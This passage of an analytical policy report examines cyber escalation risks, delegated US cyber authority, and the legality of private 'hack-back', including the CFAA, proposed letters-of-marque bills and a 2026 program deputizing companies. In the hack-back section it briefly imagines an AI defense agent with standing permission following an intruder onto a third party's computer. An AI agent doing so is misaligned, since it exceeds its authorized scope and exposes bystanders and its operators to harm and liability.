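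Finally, a state may misread what an intruder is doing. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar, calls this the "cybersecurity dilemma". Suppose the United States breaks into a Chinese military network only to learn whether China is planning an attack. China discovers the intrusion and can't tell whether the Americans are spying or preparing to shut the network down. It responds by breaking into more American networks, and the United States finds those intrusions just as threatening, though each government may believe it is only defending itself.

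Defending forward makes it harder for rivals to tell spying from preparation for an attack, because it puts more American operators inside foreign networks with permission to do more than watch. Valeriano and Jensen expect rivals to treat every intrusion as preparation for a strike. Delegation could reduce the problem if rivals knew its limits. A Chinese official who knew that American commanders had no authority to attack power stations might worry less about an American intrusion into one. But the limits in NSPM-13 are secret, so rivals have to guess what they are.

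### What ordinary people would support

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans how their country should respond to an attack on its infrastructure, in an experiment they describe in Good Authority, a political science publication. Each person read about one attack. The researchers varied how much harm it did and whether it was a cyber, air or nuclear attack, so they could compare reactions to attacks that had the same consequences but used different means.

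Support for retaliatory airstrikes depended on the means of attack, even when the number of deaths was the same. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent of respondents supported airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to picture a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker, or may find bombs more frightening. A later study, *Responding to Uncertainty*, notes that the cause of this difference is still unclear, since cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism seem to have similar psychological effects.

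The difference is modest, since more than four in ten people still wanted to bomb the country responsible for the cyberattack. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans support answering a cyberattack in kind but become willing to go further as deaths and economic damage rise. In a 2,025-person survey described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), support for retaliation fell as the government became less sure who was responsible.

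In another experiment, 800 people chose how to handle a crisis. About 52 percent opted to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted something more aggressive, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018).

These surveys are useful for judging how much public pressure a president might face after a cyberattack, but much less useful for predicting what a cyber commander would do. *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that people answering surveys tend to describe their ideals rather than how they would behave, and that surveys rarely include an opponent who reacts. In most of these experiments, respondents also imagined an attack on their own country rather than deciding whether to begin an operation, which is the decision NSPM-13 delegates.

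Healey and Jervis draw a less comforting conclusion from Kreps and Schneider's results. A victim's restraint makes an exchange less dangerous, but if Americans would respond mildly even to a deadly cyberattack, an adversary may decide that it can risk one.

### How officials behaved in wargames

Schneider also reviewed six crisis games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016. Each had 150 to 200 players, mostly government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reports that players in all but one of the games held back their own cyberattacks until conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to begin a cyberattack, and often explained that a cyberattack might lead to nuclear war.

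The American teams were even more restrained in responding to cyberattacks. None retaliated for one in any of the games, although some attacks on allied countries had effects comparable to those of a nuclear weapon. One player said, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically". Uncertainty about the attacker can't explain this, because the organizers told the players who was responsible.

In the sixth game, however, the American team's leader had a high tolerance for risk and ordered early cyberattacks on civilian and military targets, then a large conventional offensive. Schneider thinks this shows how much depends on the leader's personality. The restraint in the other five games came from people playing senior leaders, who were weighing diplomacy, the economy and the risk of nuclear war together. An officer with delegated authority and a list of permitted targets has a narrower job,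 and the games don't show whether that officer would be equally cautious.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a later game about cyber operations against nuclear command and control. The 580 players formed 115 teams at places that included military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbor stirred up an uprising and took control of a disputed region. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

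The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a way to cut the neighbor's leaders off from their nuclear weapons, with a high chance of success. They told some teams that the neighbor had the same ability against them. This produced four groups:

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
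| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

Many players on the vulnerable teams said that the vulnerability made them more careful. The teams that could attack the neighbor's command system behaved more aggressively. Many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because a country that fears losing control of its weapons has a reason to use them first. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second crisis included a campaign against the neighbor's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other methods such as air strikes or special forces.

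The players were also very confident in the exploit, even though their instructions said that nobody knew how long it would work. In the second crisis, 82 percent of the teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92 percent of the teams that had an exploit and were vulnerable. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyberattack on nuclear command systems was less escalatory than other options because it was covert. This is nearly the opposite of the caution in the earlier games, so leaders may be less restrained about using cyber weapons once they have one that they expect to work.

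Vulnerable teams did become dangerous in another way, because many protected their ability to retaliate by giving lower-level commanders advance permission to launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbor about the order. Under such an order, an American cyber operation that the United States regards as temporary and bloodless could start a nuclear war. The American commander would be unable to tell whether the target had given the order.

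The game is better evidence about which ideas people find tempting in a crisis than about how often a real cabinet would act on them. The teams had no live opponent, weren't told what their first decisions had caused, and knew that no one would die. The exploit was deliberately stronger than real ones are likely to be. The four groups averaged fewer than 30 teams each, so the gap between 11 and 21 percent represents only a handful of teams.

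### How rival states have responded

Valeriano, Jensen and their colleagues collected 272 publicly documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. In 54 of those cases, the response was minor, such as defacing a website or briefly flooding it with traffic. The responses were usually no more severe than the original operation.

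The other 35 responses were more serious, and 25 of them were by the United States against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Valeriano and Jensen describe these as precise counterattacks, made after watching the intruders for a period. So the United States was already responding forcefully at times before the 2018 delegation, and no publicly visible escalatory spiral followed.

The updated data contain 433 incidents through 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruptions and about 11 percent did more serious damage. The severity scale runs from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass deaths. Few incidents reached five or six, and none scored higher. The number of level-four incidents more than doubled from the previous version, to 115, but a more thorough search may partly explain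 the increase.

Public data of this kind can undercount or overcount retaliation. They leave out operations that nobody discovered or attributed in public, including any retaliation that the victim kept quiet. They may also count coincidences as retaliation, because China and the United States hack each other so often that a Chinese operation within a year of an American one may be unrelated. The researchers excluded criminals and other private groups unless they were acting for a state, so the data can't show how a gang would respond to a takedown.

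The dates are a bigger problem for judging delegation, because all 272 operations in the first analysis took place before NSPM-13 and the updated data cover only a little over two years after it. Valeriano and Jensen think the rules shouldn't be loosened because a more aggressive policy could destroy the restraint they found. That fear is reasonable, but their figures don't test it. A fair test would compare how rivals responded to similar American operations before and after August 2018, and would need the classified record.

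### What the scholars disagree about

Most practitioners and academics assumed until fairly recently that cyber operations were dangerously escalatory, but the Atlantic Council says wargames, surveys, statistics and case studies have shifted opinion the other way. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, offers one of the fullest explanations of why escalation is rare. Secrecy lets both governments avoid a public confrontation, which gives them time to calm down. Leaders also hesitate to waste access to an enemy's network on sabotage because it is valuable for spying.

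The Lonergans gave other reasons in an earlier article, which Erica Lonergan published under the name Borghard. A cyber weapon may not be ready when a sudden crisis begins. Its effects are uncertain and often limited, and using it shows the enemy which weakness to repair. A government that wants to escalate therefore has better tools. The Lonergans make one exception. Nuclear and conventional forces depend on digital systems, some of which they share, so a cyber operation could cause unintended escalation, especially if it threatened nuclear command and control.

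This account explains the past well, but some of the restraint it describes depends on obstacles that delegation is meant to reduce. If the Pentagon succeeds in its aim of preparing access in advance and having operations ready at short notice, a shortage of usable cyber weapons will restrain it less than before. Losing intelligence would still be a reason to hesitate, if the person approving the operation cares about it.

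Cyber operations have so far tended to relieve pressure, according to both Healey, who helped set up the first American military cyber command in 1998, and Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on how defensive measures can provoke rivals. A leader who feels compelled to respond can disrupt a computer system instead of killing people. For example, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) reports that after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia answered with economic threats and floods of internet traffic rather than military force.

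But Healey and Jervis think this depends on both sides wanting to avoid a war. They describe three ways it could change. Cyber conflict could become serious enough to cause a crisis. A crisis over something else could make governments willing to try riskier cyber operations. And once war looks likely, each side could be tempted to strike first, because cyber weapons work best when they are a surprise and may stop working when the enemy updates its software. They compare this pressure to the mobilization timetables that hurried European governments into the First World War.

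Healey and Jervis also argue that conflict within cyberspace has been growing steadily worse. They cite increasingly damaging attacks and the growth of the Pentagon's central cyber force from about 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. These figures are a weak measure of escalation on their own, because the whole economy moved online over the same period. They reply that technology can't explain everything. For example, campaign emails had been stolen before 2016, but publishing them to influence an election was new.

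*Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (September 2026), by Healey and his Columbia colleague Jack Snyder, a political scientist, extended this argument to Cyber Command's doctrine. They think tacit limits could develop if each side only wanted a reasonable share of the benefits of hacking. But American officials now speak of dominating cyberspace, and Russia and China believe their own security depends on aggressive operations. In such a contest, each government considers its own moves acceptable and the other side's treacherous, so an operation meant to mark a boundary may look like another violation. Healey and Snyder argue that decades without cyber operations causing a war, during an unusually long peace between great powers, can't establish what will happen in a worse period.

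Schneider argued in the Wall Street Journal in April 2022 that norms against escalation were taking hold. Lin wrote a month later that he disagreed with much of her argument, though he didn't explain his reasons in detail. In the same article, he makes a point that the reassuring studies mostly don't address. He thinks strategic effects are more likely to come from many cyber weapons used together than from one. An effects ceiling that caps each operation separately would not limit their combined effect. Twenty small disruptions of an enemy's communications could each be within a commander's authority, but together they might look to the enemy like the start of an invasion.

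Schneider's own later research partly supports Lin. In her 2023 wargame, players readily attacked nuclear command systems. But she found little sign that fear of cyberattacks makes leaders use nuclear weapons first, which fits her more reassuring view. Lin, the Lonergans and Schneider therefore agree about which targets are most dangerous, though they disagree about how much to worry in general.

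### The conflicts with Iran

The best-known example of a cyber operation easing tensions comes from Iran. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed Cyber Command to attack Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. This shows that cyber operations can be a useful alternative to bombing. But the president made the substitution himself while weighing both options, so the case doesn't show that a commander acting alone would have chosen the right moment.

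The relief was also temporary. In January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals, and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

In June 2025, cyber operations accompanied a war rather than substituting for one. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13. Within a week, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow, which researchers widely link to Israel, said it had attacked an Iranian state bank and a cryptocurrency exchange. On June 22, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites with Cyber Command's support. Iran responded to the bombing the next day by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire soon followed. No public evidence suggests that the cyber operations affected Iran's decision to fire the missiles.

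Because Cyber Command's operations in the 2026 war remain undisclosed, outsiders can't tell whether they shortened the fighting, provoked anything or made no difference.

No known cyberattack caused either war with Iran, which supports those who doubt that cyber operations escalate. Healey and Jervis can answer that cyber operations did not prevent the wars either, although the American and Israeli governments could have used them as a substitute for bombing, as Trump did in 2019. They also expected militaries to use cyber weapons alongside conventional ones once war came. Neither war tests their main fear, that cyber weapons could push two governments into a war they would otherwise have avoided, because the American and Israeli governments chose to bomb Iran. The wars are also poor evidence about a crisis with Russia or China, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

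### When does delegation look safe?

Delegation looks reasonably safe for brief disruptive operations like those against TrickBot and the Internet Research Agency. They did little or no physical damage, took place when neither government was expecting a war, and hit targets whose loss for a few days would not make a government fear an attack. No visible military response followed. If commanders repeat such operations under similar conditions, the White House would probably learn little by examining each case.

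The case for delegation is weaker for military networks, even when the planned effect is small. A Russian or Chinese officer who loses contact with part of an air defense system may have only minutes to decide whether the cause is a malfunction or the start of an attack. For systems that carry nuclear orders or warn of incoming missiles, the available evidence favors leaving the decision to attack with the president. The wargame suggests that people overrate both the reliability and the subtlety of such attacks, and commanders whose job is to use these tools may be especially likely to do so.

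Nobody has publicly tested delegated cyber authority in an acute crisis between nuclear powers. In a worrying precedent from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American naval commanders used depth charges against Soviet submarines carrying nuclear weapons. They were following an established procedure that their superiors had approved in calmer times. Healey and Jervis expect cyber units in a future crisis to have even more freedom than those commanders had. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that governments could accidentally cross a threshold if they hand such decisions to less qualified AI agents for the sake of speed.

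A government could reduce this risk by narrowing the authority when tension rises. For example, a standing order could let Cyber Command disrupt a Russian propaganda company in ordinary times but require new approval once either country raises the alert level of its nuclear forces. It could also limit the total number of operations against one country in a week, to address Lin's concern about many small effects adding up. The disadvantage is that commanders would have to start asking for permission when the White House was busiest and a delay could do the most harm. The government might reasonably accept the risk of leaving the authority in place for a ransomware server that is attacking hospitals, but waiting for the president would usually be safer if the target were a server inside the Russian military.

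## May a company strike back on its own authority?

In the United States, a company may not strike back on its own authority. It may defend its own network as aggressively as it likes, but it commits a federal crime if it breaks into or disables someone else's computer, even one that is attacking it at that moment. Since 2017, members of Congress have introduced bills to change this, first by excusing victims who hack back and later by letting the president license private hackers, but none has passed. The August 2026 memorandum does not authorize a company to act alone, because it covers only vetted companies under federal oversight, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's summary.

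### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The hospital's technicians would break it if they entered the server and copied the decryption keys, because the act forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorization. Stopping the attacking program would be a further offense, because the act also forbids damaging a computer without authorization and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The act would apply even though the server is in Rotterdam, because it covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communication.

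Taking information normally carries up to a year in prison for a first offense, or up to five years if the information is worth more than $5,000, as the keys to a hospital's records would be. Intentional damage can bring up to ten years if it causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year or impairs someone's medical care. If the server was the Rotterdam dentist's hijacked machine, the dentist could sue the hospital if the losses met the same $5,000 threshold.

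The act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so FBI agents with a warrant can do what the technicians cannot. Victims have no such exemption, and in its 2018 guidance the Justice Department tells them not to access, modify or damage a computer they do not own or operate, even if it appears to have been involved in the attack.

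*Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service analysis, concludes that the CFAA generally prohibits private parties from hacking back, but notes that federal courts have not settled the matter. Prosecutors may not be eager to bring a test case. *Cyber Security Active Defense* (Harrington, 2014) quotes one speaker who said that hacking back "technically violates the law" but that prosecution was unlikely. That may well be right, but if it is wrong, the employee who hacked back would be the defendant.

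### Why self-defense has not been an excuse

American law lets people use some force to protect their property, so it may seem odd that the hospital can't strike back. In *The Hackback Debate*, Baker, Kerr and Volokh argued about whether it can.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, pointed out that federal courts accept self-defense even when a statute doesn't mention it. The federal assault law, for example, has no exception for people who hit an attacker, but they can still plead self-defense. He thought courts should also presume that people can plead defense of property when the property is a computer network. On this view, the hospital might lawfully disable the server while it is scrambling files, but not a week later, when that would be punishment rather than defense.

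Orin Kerr, a former computer crime prosecutor, replied that the Supreme Court had made such defenses depend on what Congress would have wanted for each offense. When Congress considered which intrusions to permit under the CFAA, it exempted only government agencies. Kerr also found only about 30 federal criminal cases that applied or discussed defense of property, nearly all about physical assaults. Volokh answered that minor scuffles over property rarely interest federal prosecutors, so finding so few cases proves little. Kerr acknowledged that, without a ruling on computer intrusions, both of them were guessing.

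Stewart Baker, a former official at the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, argued instead from the wording of the CFAA, which forbids access "without authorization" but doesn't define authorization. He said that a victim pursuing its own stolen data has a right to enter the computer that holds it. Kerr said that trespass law gives nobody a right to break into a house to get their belongings back. Someone who breaks in to rescue a person may be able to plead necessity, but Baker doubted that federal law recognizes that defense.

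Kerr's reading seems the safer prediction of how courts would rule, and the Justice Department's advice is consistent with it. A hospital that acted on Volokh's reading would be asking a technician to risk prison if the courts disagreed.

### Decoys, beacons and sinkholes

Defenders have much more freedom on their own machines. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that actions inside an organization's own network are generally lawful, while anything that reaches beyond it brings legal risk. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due for renewal in 2026, similarly lets organizations monitor their networks and take defensive measures on their own systems, but not operate against an attacker's.

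Decoys such as the hospital's fake patient database are usually safe because the attacker comes to the defender. Raghavan and colleagues describe a company that has caught fraudsters trying to trick its finance chief into sending money. The company builds a convincing payment site, invites the fraudsters to log in and enter their bank details, and records their traffic.

Whether a tracking beacon is lawful can depend on where it runs. On the hospital's own network, the beacon may report that someone has opened the marked file. If it keeps reporting from a thief's laptop, Raghavan and colleagues think it could violate the CFAA. Software that records the thief's keystrokes could also break wiretapping laws.

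A sinkhole redirects traffic meant for a malicious web address to a server that defenders control, so infected machines stop receiving instructions. The hospital can do this for its own computers by changing its network settings. Redirecting infected computers everywhere requires control of the address itself. In 2017 the Justice Department obtained a court order to do this to Kelihos, a criminal network of tens of thousands of hijacked computers, and replaced the criminals' servers with substitutes.

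Sometimes malware contacts a web address that nobody owns, and a defender can register it without breaking into anything. In May 2017, the ransomware worm WannaCry was disrupting British hospitals when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered address. He registered the address for about ten dollars. The worm turned out to shut itself down whenever it got an answer, so registering the address stopped most of the outbreak.

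Automating the defense does not change what a company may legally do. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an AI agent with standing permission to test its company's network and take active measures. An intruder has taken over a machine on that network, and the agent queries it like any other. If the agent follows the intruder onto a third party's computer, the company could face the same liability as if an employee had done so.

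### The law where the server stands

An American exemption would not bind a Dutch prosecutor. Dutch law makes it a crime to enter a computer intentionally and unlawfully, punishable by up to two years in prison, or four if the intruder copies data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also forbids unauthorized access, including by someone abroad who enters a computer in Britain. The United States, the Netherlands and Britain all belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires members to outlaw access "without right". Baker thought this wording might allow a victim to pursue stolen data. Dutch law restricts even the police, who need a judge's approval to hack a suspect's computer and may do so only for serious crimes.

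In 2025, Japan went further than most countries by passing a law that lets the police and the military disable servers being used in attacks, normally with approval from an independent commission. The law does not give this power to the companies under attack.

Even if American law allowed hacking back, a technician who did it could still be arrested on a trip to Amsterdam. Large companies are especially exposed to foreign law because they have offices, employees and bank accounts in many of the countries where attackers rent servers.

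### Three bills

Attempts to change American law have taken two approaches. Representatives Tom Graves, a Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017) to protect victims from prosecution for hacking back. More recent bills would revive letters of marque, an old form of government commission. Representative David Schweikert, a Republican, introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* in August 2025, and Senator Mike Lee, also a Republican, introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* in July 2026.

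| | Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act | Scam Farms bill | Lee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The victim of a persistent intrusion, or someone acting at its direction | Anyone the president commissions | Anyone the president commissions |
| Against whom | Whoever is attacking the victim's network | Members of cybercrime enterprises abroad, including foreign governments | Foreign people and groups on a public list |
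| What they could do | Enter the attacker's computer to identify, monitor or disrupt | Seize people and property | Spy, disrupt, destroy and seize assets, using malware |
| Check before acting | Notice to the FBI | A commission and a bond | A commission and a bond |
| Could an injured bystander sue in the US? | Yes | No special rule | Not over acts the commission expressly authorizes |

The 2017 bill was the most cautious. It would have legalized beacons if the thief had carried the code away and the code did not destroy data, cripple the thief's computer or open a back door. A victim who entered the attacker's computer would have had only a defense in a criminal trial, and would have lost it by intentionally destroying other people's data or endangering public health. The defense would have expired after two years.

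Before acting, the victim would have had to tell the FBI what had happened, which computer it meant to enter and how it would avoid harming others' machines, and then wait for a reply. Berris describes the 2019 version as generally requiring the FBI's approval in advance, but the 2017 text required only that the FBI acknowledge receiving the notice. The FBI could have delayed an operation by not answering, but would have had no formal power to forbid one. Victims could also have asked for the FBI's advice under a voluntary pilot program.

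The bill would have forbidden intrusive access to an "intermediary" computer, meaning one the attacker used but did not own or mainly control. It would probably have let the hospital enter the rented server in Rotterdam, which the gang controls, but probably not the dentist's machine, which the gang has hijacked. At two in the morning the hospital could not tell which of the two it was about to enter. It might have kept its defense after an honest mistake, because the bill ruled out only intentional intrusions, but the dentist could still have sued.

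The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*. Graves tried again in June 2019, this time with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, arguing that technology had "outpaced public policy" (The Washington Times, 2019). The 2019 bill kept the defense to prosecution and also died in committee, according to LegiScan. A 2021 Senate proposal would only have directed the Department of Homeland Security to study the idea.

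### What the letters of marque would license

A letter of marque was a government's commission to a private shipowner to capture enemy ships. The owner paid for the ship and crew and made money by selling what they captured. The Constitution lets Congress grant such letters, and the young United States relied on them because it had hardly any navy. In the War of 1812, American privateers captured more than three times as many British vessels as the navy did, according to Aspen Digital, a policy program of the Aspen Institute. Aspen Digital also argues that the 1856 Declaration of Paris abolished privateering under international law, which is a slight overstatement because the United States never signed the declaration, though it too gave up the practice.

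A company with such a letter would be acting on authority delegated by the president, much as the secretary of defense does, and not on its own. The hospital could use a letter of marque to respond that night only if it already had one and the president had already listed the gang.

David Schweikert's office presents his bill as a way to deputize "licensed cyber operators" in *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), which uses a different title from the bill itself. But the bill's text never mentions hacking by the people it would license. It would let the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons" to seize suspected criminals and their property abroad. Taken literally, that covers kidnapping a scammer in Cambodia. Because the bill counts foreign governments as possible criminal enterprises, it could also cover seizing a government's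 property.

Lee's bill would let license holders hack foreign "designated cyberthreats" with malware and take their cryptocurrency. They would have to post a bond, keep logs for five years and avoid knowingly targeting Americans. But the bill sets no expiration date, no limit on effects beyond what is necessary for the operation, and no duty to report. The president could decide whether to add these terms to each letter.

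Lee's bill also lacks the main safeguard of the old privateering system. A privateer normally had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful before anyone could sell the ship. A neutral merchant whose ship was captured could ask the court to return it. The bill provides no court to decide whether a seized cryptocurrency wallet belonged to a criminal, and someone whose money a license holder took by mistake might not be able to sue.

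The bill also doesn't clearly state how much of the recovered money the hackers keep. In *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Mike Lee's office, the senator describes hackers "splitting the profits with the federal government". The bill's text lets the president take up to 15 percent of what they recover to fund bounties, but another clause sends recovered money not spent on bounties or rewards to a federal fund for crime victims.

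Lee's bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *S. 5000 (119th)*. Representative Tim Burchett's version went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which has also had Schweikert's bill since 2025. Neither Lee's bill nor Schweikert's had left committee by September 2026, and any bill not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will lapse. In *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism*, Waterman (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a different proposal, a pilot program for private-sector hacking.

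### Would private hack-back help?

Supporters point out that the police cannot reach most attackers. According to the 2017 bill, the Justice Department prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015. In 2022 the FBI received about 800,000 cybercrime complaints. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one prosecution can cover thousands of victims and many complaints involve no break-in, but the gap is still very large. Baker adds that the government doesn't have enough skilled people to wait for intruders inside every large company's network, and that the companies would not want them there.

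This is a good argument for more capacity, but a company that hacks back cannot arrest anyone either. It can interrupt the attack, often only until the criminals rent another server, or it can gather information, which is what mostly interests Baker. He noticed that the tools hackers use to control victims' computers are full of flaws, so a defender might follow the connection back to the intruder's machine and identify the person using it.

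Google seems to have done something similar after discovering in December 2009 that intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property. The New York Times reported that Google's engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of the attack. They found evidence there of attacks on at least 33 other companies and came to believe that the operation was being run from mainland China. Google then disclosed the attack publicly. No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone at the company, and it is not publicly known whether the computer's owner had agreed to the access.

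This case is probably the best argument for hack-back, because Google's engineers found other victims who may not have known they had been robbed. But it also shows why disabling the apparent source of an attack can be a mistake. The computer in Taiwan was evidently a relay, and wiping it would have destroyed the evidence, possibly damaged an innocent owner's property, and left the people responsible free to use another machine.

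Attackers could also exploit a right to strike back. Kerr describes a "bankshot" attack, in which someone who wants to harm a business routes attacks on other companies through that business's computers and waits for the victims to retaliate. Two companies could even end up attacking each other. Baker replies that he opposes blind retaliation too and wants careful, targeted operations. A skilled team might well avoid the trap, but a law that excused hack-back would also cover less skilled teams, and criminals would plan attacks to exploit them.

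Baker also answers the objection about innocent machines. He asks what further harm the dentist suffers when another victim searches for evidence on a computer the gang is already using as it likes. This argument is fairly persuasive if the other victim only reads the gang's files, though the computer may also hold patients' records. It fails if the other victim disables the computer, because the dentist was still using it to run the practice. Volokh, who is sympathetic to digital self-defense, worried about hijacked computers at hospitals, airports and emergency call centers, where an interruption could kill someone. Striking back at rented servers can be risky too, since several customers may share the same physical equipment.

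The Justice Department warns that a private intrusion can spoil an investigation, because criminals who notice it may change their methods. In July 2022, for example, the FBI got into the network of Hive, a ransomware gang that had attacked hospitals, and stayed there secretly for about six months. It gave decryption keys to more than 300 organizations under attack and, by its estimate, spared victims $130 million in ransom payments. It then took down the gang's servers with German and Dutch help. If one victim had broken into the network that autumn and alerted the gang, the others might have lost their source of keys.

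Retaliation is another danger. Blue Security, a small Israeli firm, fought junk email by having its customers' computers send masses of complaints to the spammers' websites. In May 2006 a spammer responded with a flood of traffic that knocked the firm offline. Blue Security redirected its web address to its blog, and the flood then took down the company hosting the blog, along with many other people's blogs. Blue Security gave up within weeks and went out of business. It had not broken into any computers, and a company that did so against an opponent more powerful than a spammer could face worse retaliation.

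A state can do much more damage in retaliation. Raghavan and colleagues report that when the FBI took control of a network of hijacked devices used by the Chinese group Flax Typhoon, the hackers attacked the bureau and its partners, and stopped only when they realized they were fighting the FBI. Private companies, they say, will not have that protection.

Finally, much of the appeal of paying private hackers is that it would bring more talented people into the work. But a firm that earns a share of what it seizes has a reason to go after full cryptocurrency wallets instead of the server attacking a hospital, since that server may contain nothing of value. The firm also has a reason to resolve doubts about ownership in its own favor. Prize courts existed partly because the owners of privateering ships had the same temptation. A flat fee for each completed operation would weaken these incentives,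 though the firm would still profit from finding more targets.

### What court orders and hosting companies can do

Companies already disrupt criminals' servers lawfully by persuading a provider to cut them off or getting a court to order the provider to do so. Microsoft has done this for years. In 2013 it worked with the FBI and used a civil seizure warrant against a criminal network that had stolen more than $500 million from banks. In its 2020 action against TrickBot, it argued in part that the criminals were infringing its copyrights and trademarks. Google began similar work in 2026, when it used court orders to remove dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, a service that hid its users' locations by routing their traffic through other people's devices.

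A judge's approval does not guarantee a careful operation. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company that lets people reach a home computer or security camera under a fixed name. The judge issued the order without hearing No-IP's side. Criminals were using some of the names to control infected machines, and Microsoft planned to block them and let everyone else through, but its servers could not handle the traffic. By No-IP's account, millions of names stopped working, and most belonged to innocent people. No-IP said that Microsoft had never contacted it about the problem, and that it would have blocked the abusive names itself.

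The case is uncomfortable for opponents of hack-back because a rich, expert company with a court's permission still cut off a large number of innocent users. A private break-in with no judge involved would be unlikely to go better on average. No-IP at least knew within hours who had taken its domains and which court to go to. It got them back within days, and the two companies settled the case in July. If an unknown hacker wipes a server, its owner doesn't know whom to take to court or settle with.

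Court orders can do lasting damage to a criminal network when the police also arrest the person who runs it. Police in Spain arrested the alleged operator of Kelihos just as the Justice Department took over his network, and he later pleaded guilty. TrickBot's operators remained free and were threatening hospitals again within weeks. Operators who avoid arrest can thus recover from a lawful takedown much as they can from a Cyber Command operation. Nobody has published a good comparison of how long each kind of disruption lasts.

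Court orders are also too slow for the hospital that night, since preparing a case usually takes weeks. A phone call to the hosting company may be quick enough, because an honest host can suspend the server in minutes. The host also knows whether the customer is a dentist. This depends on someone answering the phone, so hosting companies could help a lot, at little cost, by keeping an emergency line for attacks on hospitals.

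That leaves servers in countries whose police won't help, run by hosts that ignore complaints, often because criminals are their best customers. The hospital has no lawful way to disable such a server. A private break-in would also be most dangerous here, because the gang may have a government's protection. If someone has to disable the server, government operators are better placed to do it. They can check whether the FBI is already inside, and if a state retaliated, it would at least be against another state instead of a hospital.

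## What does the August 2026 US program let private companies do?

The program lets vetted American companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf, either to spy on the groups or to disrupt and destroy their systems. Companies may propose operations, but federal officials must approve each one in writing before it begins. By early December 2026, almost four months after President Trump signed the memorandum, nobody had publicly named a participating company, and there was no public sign that one had carried out an operation.

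### From the March order to the August memorandum

On March 6, 2026, the day the administration published its cyber strategy, Trump signed Executive Order 14390 on cybercrime and fraud. According to The Paypers' *Trump signs executive order targeting cyber-enabled fraud and scams*, the order called for a review of the operational, technical, diplomatic and regulatory tools available against foreign criminal organizations. It also required officials to write an action plan identifying the groups behind scam centers and to set up a dedicated operational cell.

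The order did not specify what companies would do. Shortly after the strategy came out, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, described companies sharing information and capabilities so that the government could respond. He said he did not mean companies taking part in an offensive campaign.

By August 2026 the administration wanted private companies to hack cybercriminals too. A White House fact sheet justifies the program partly by citing the more than $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Losses that large are a good reason to act against the criminals, but they don't show that breaking into the criminals' computers would reduce the losses much.

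The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the program in the National Coordination Center. The center grew out of an executive order on immigration enforcement that Trump signed on his first day back in office.

### One operation from start to finish

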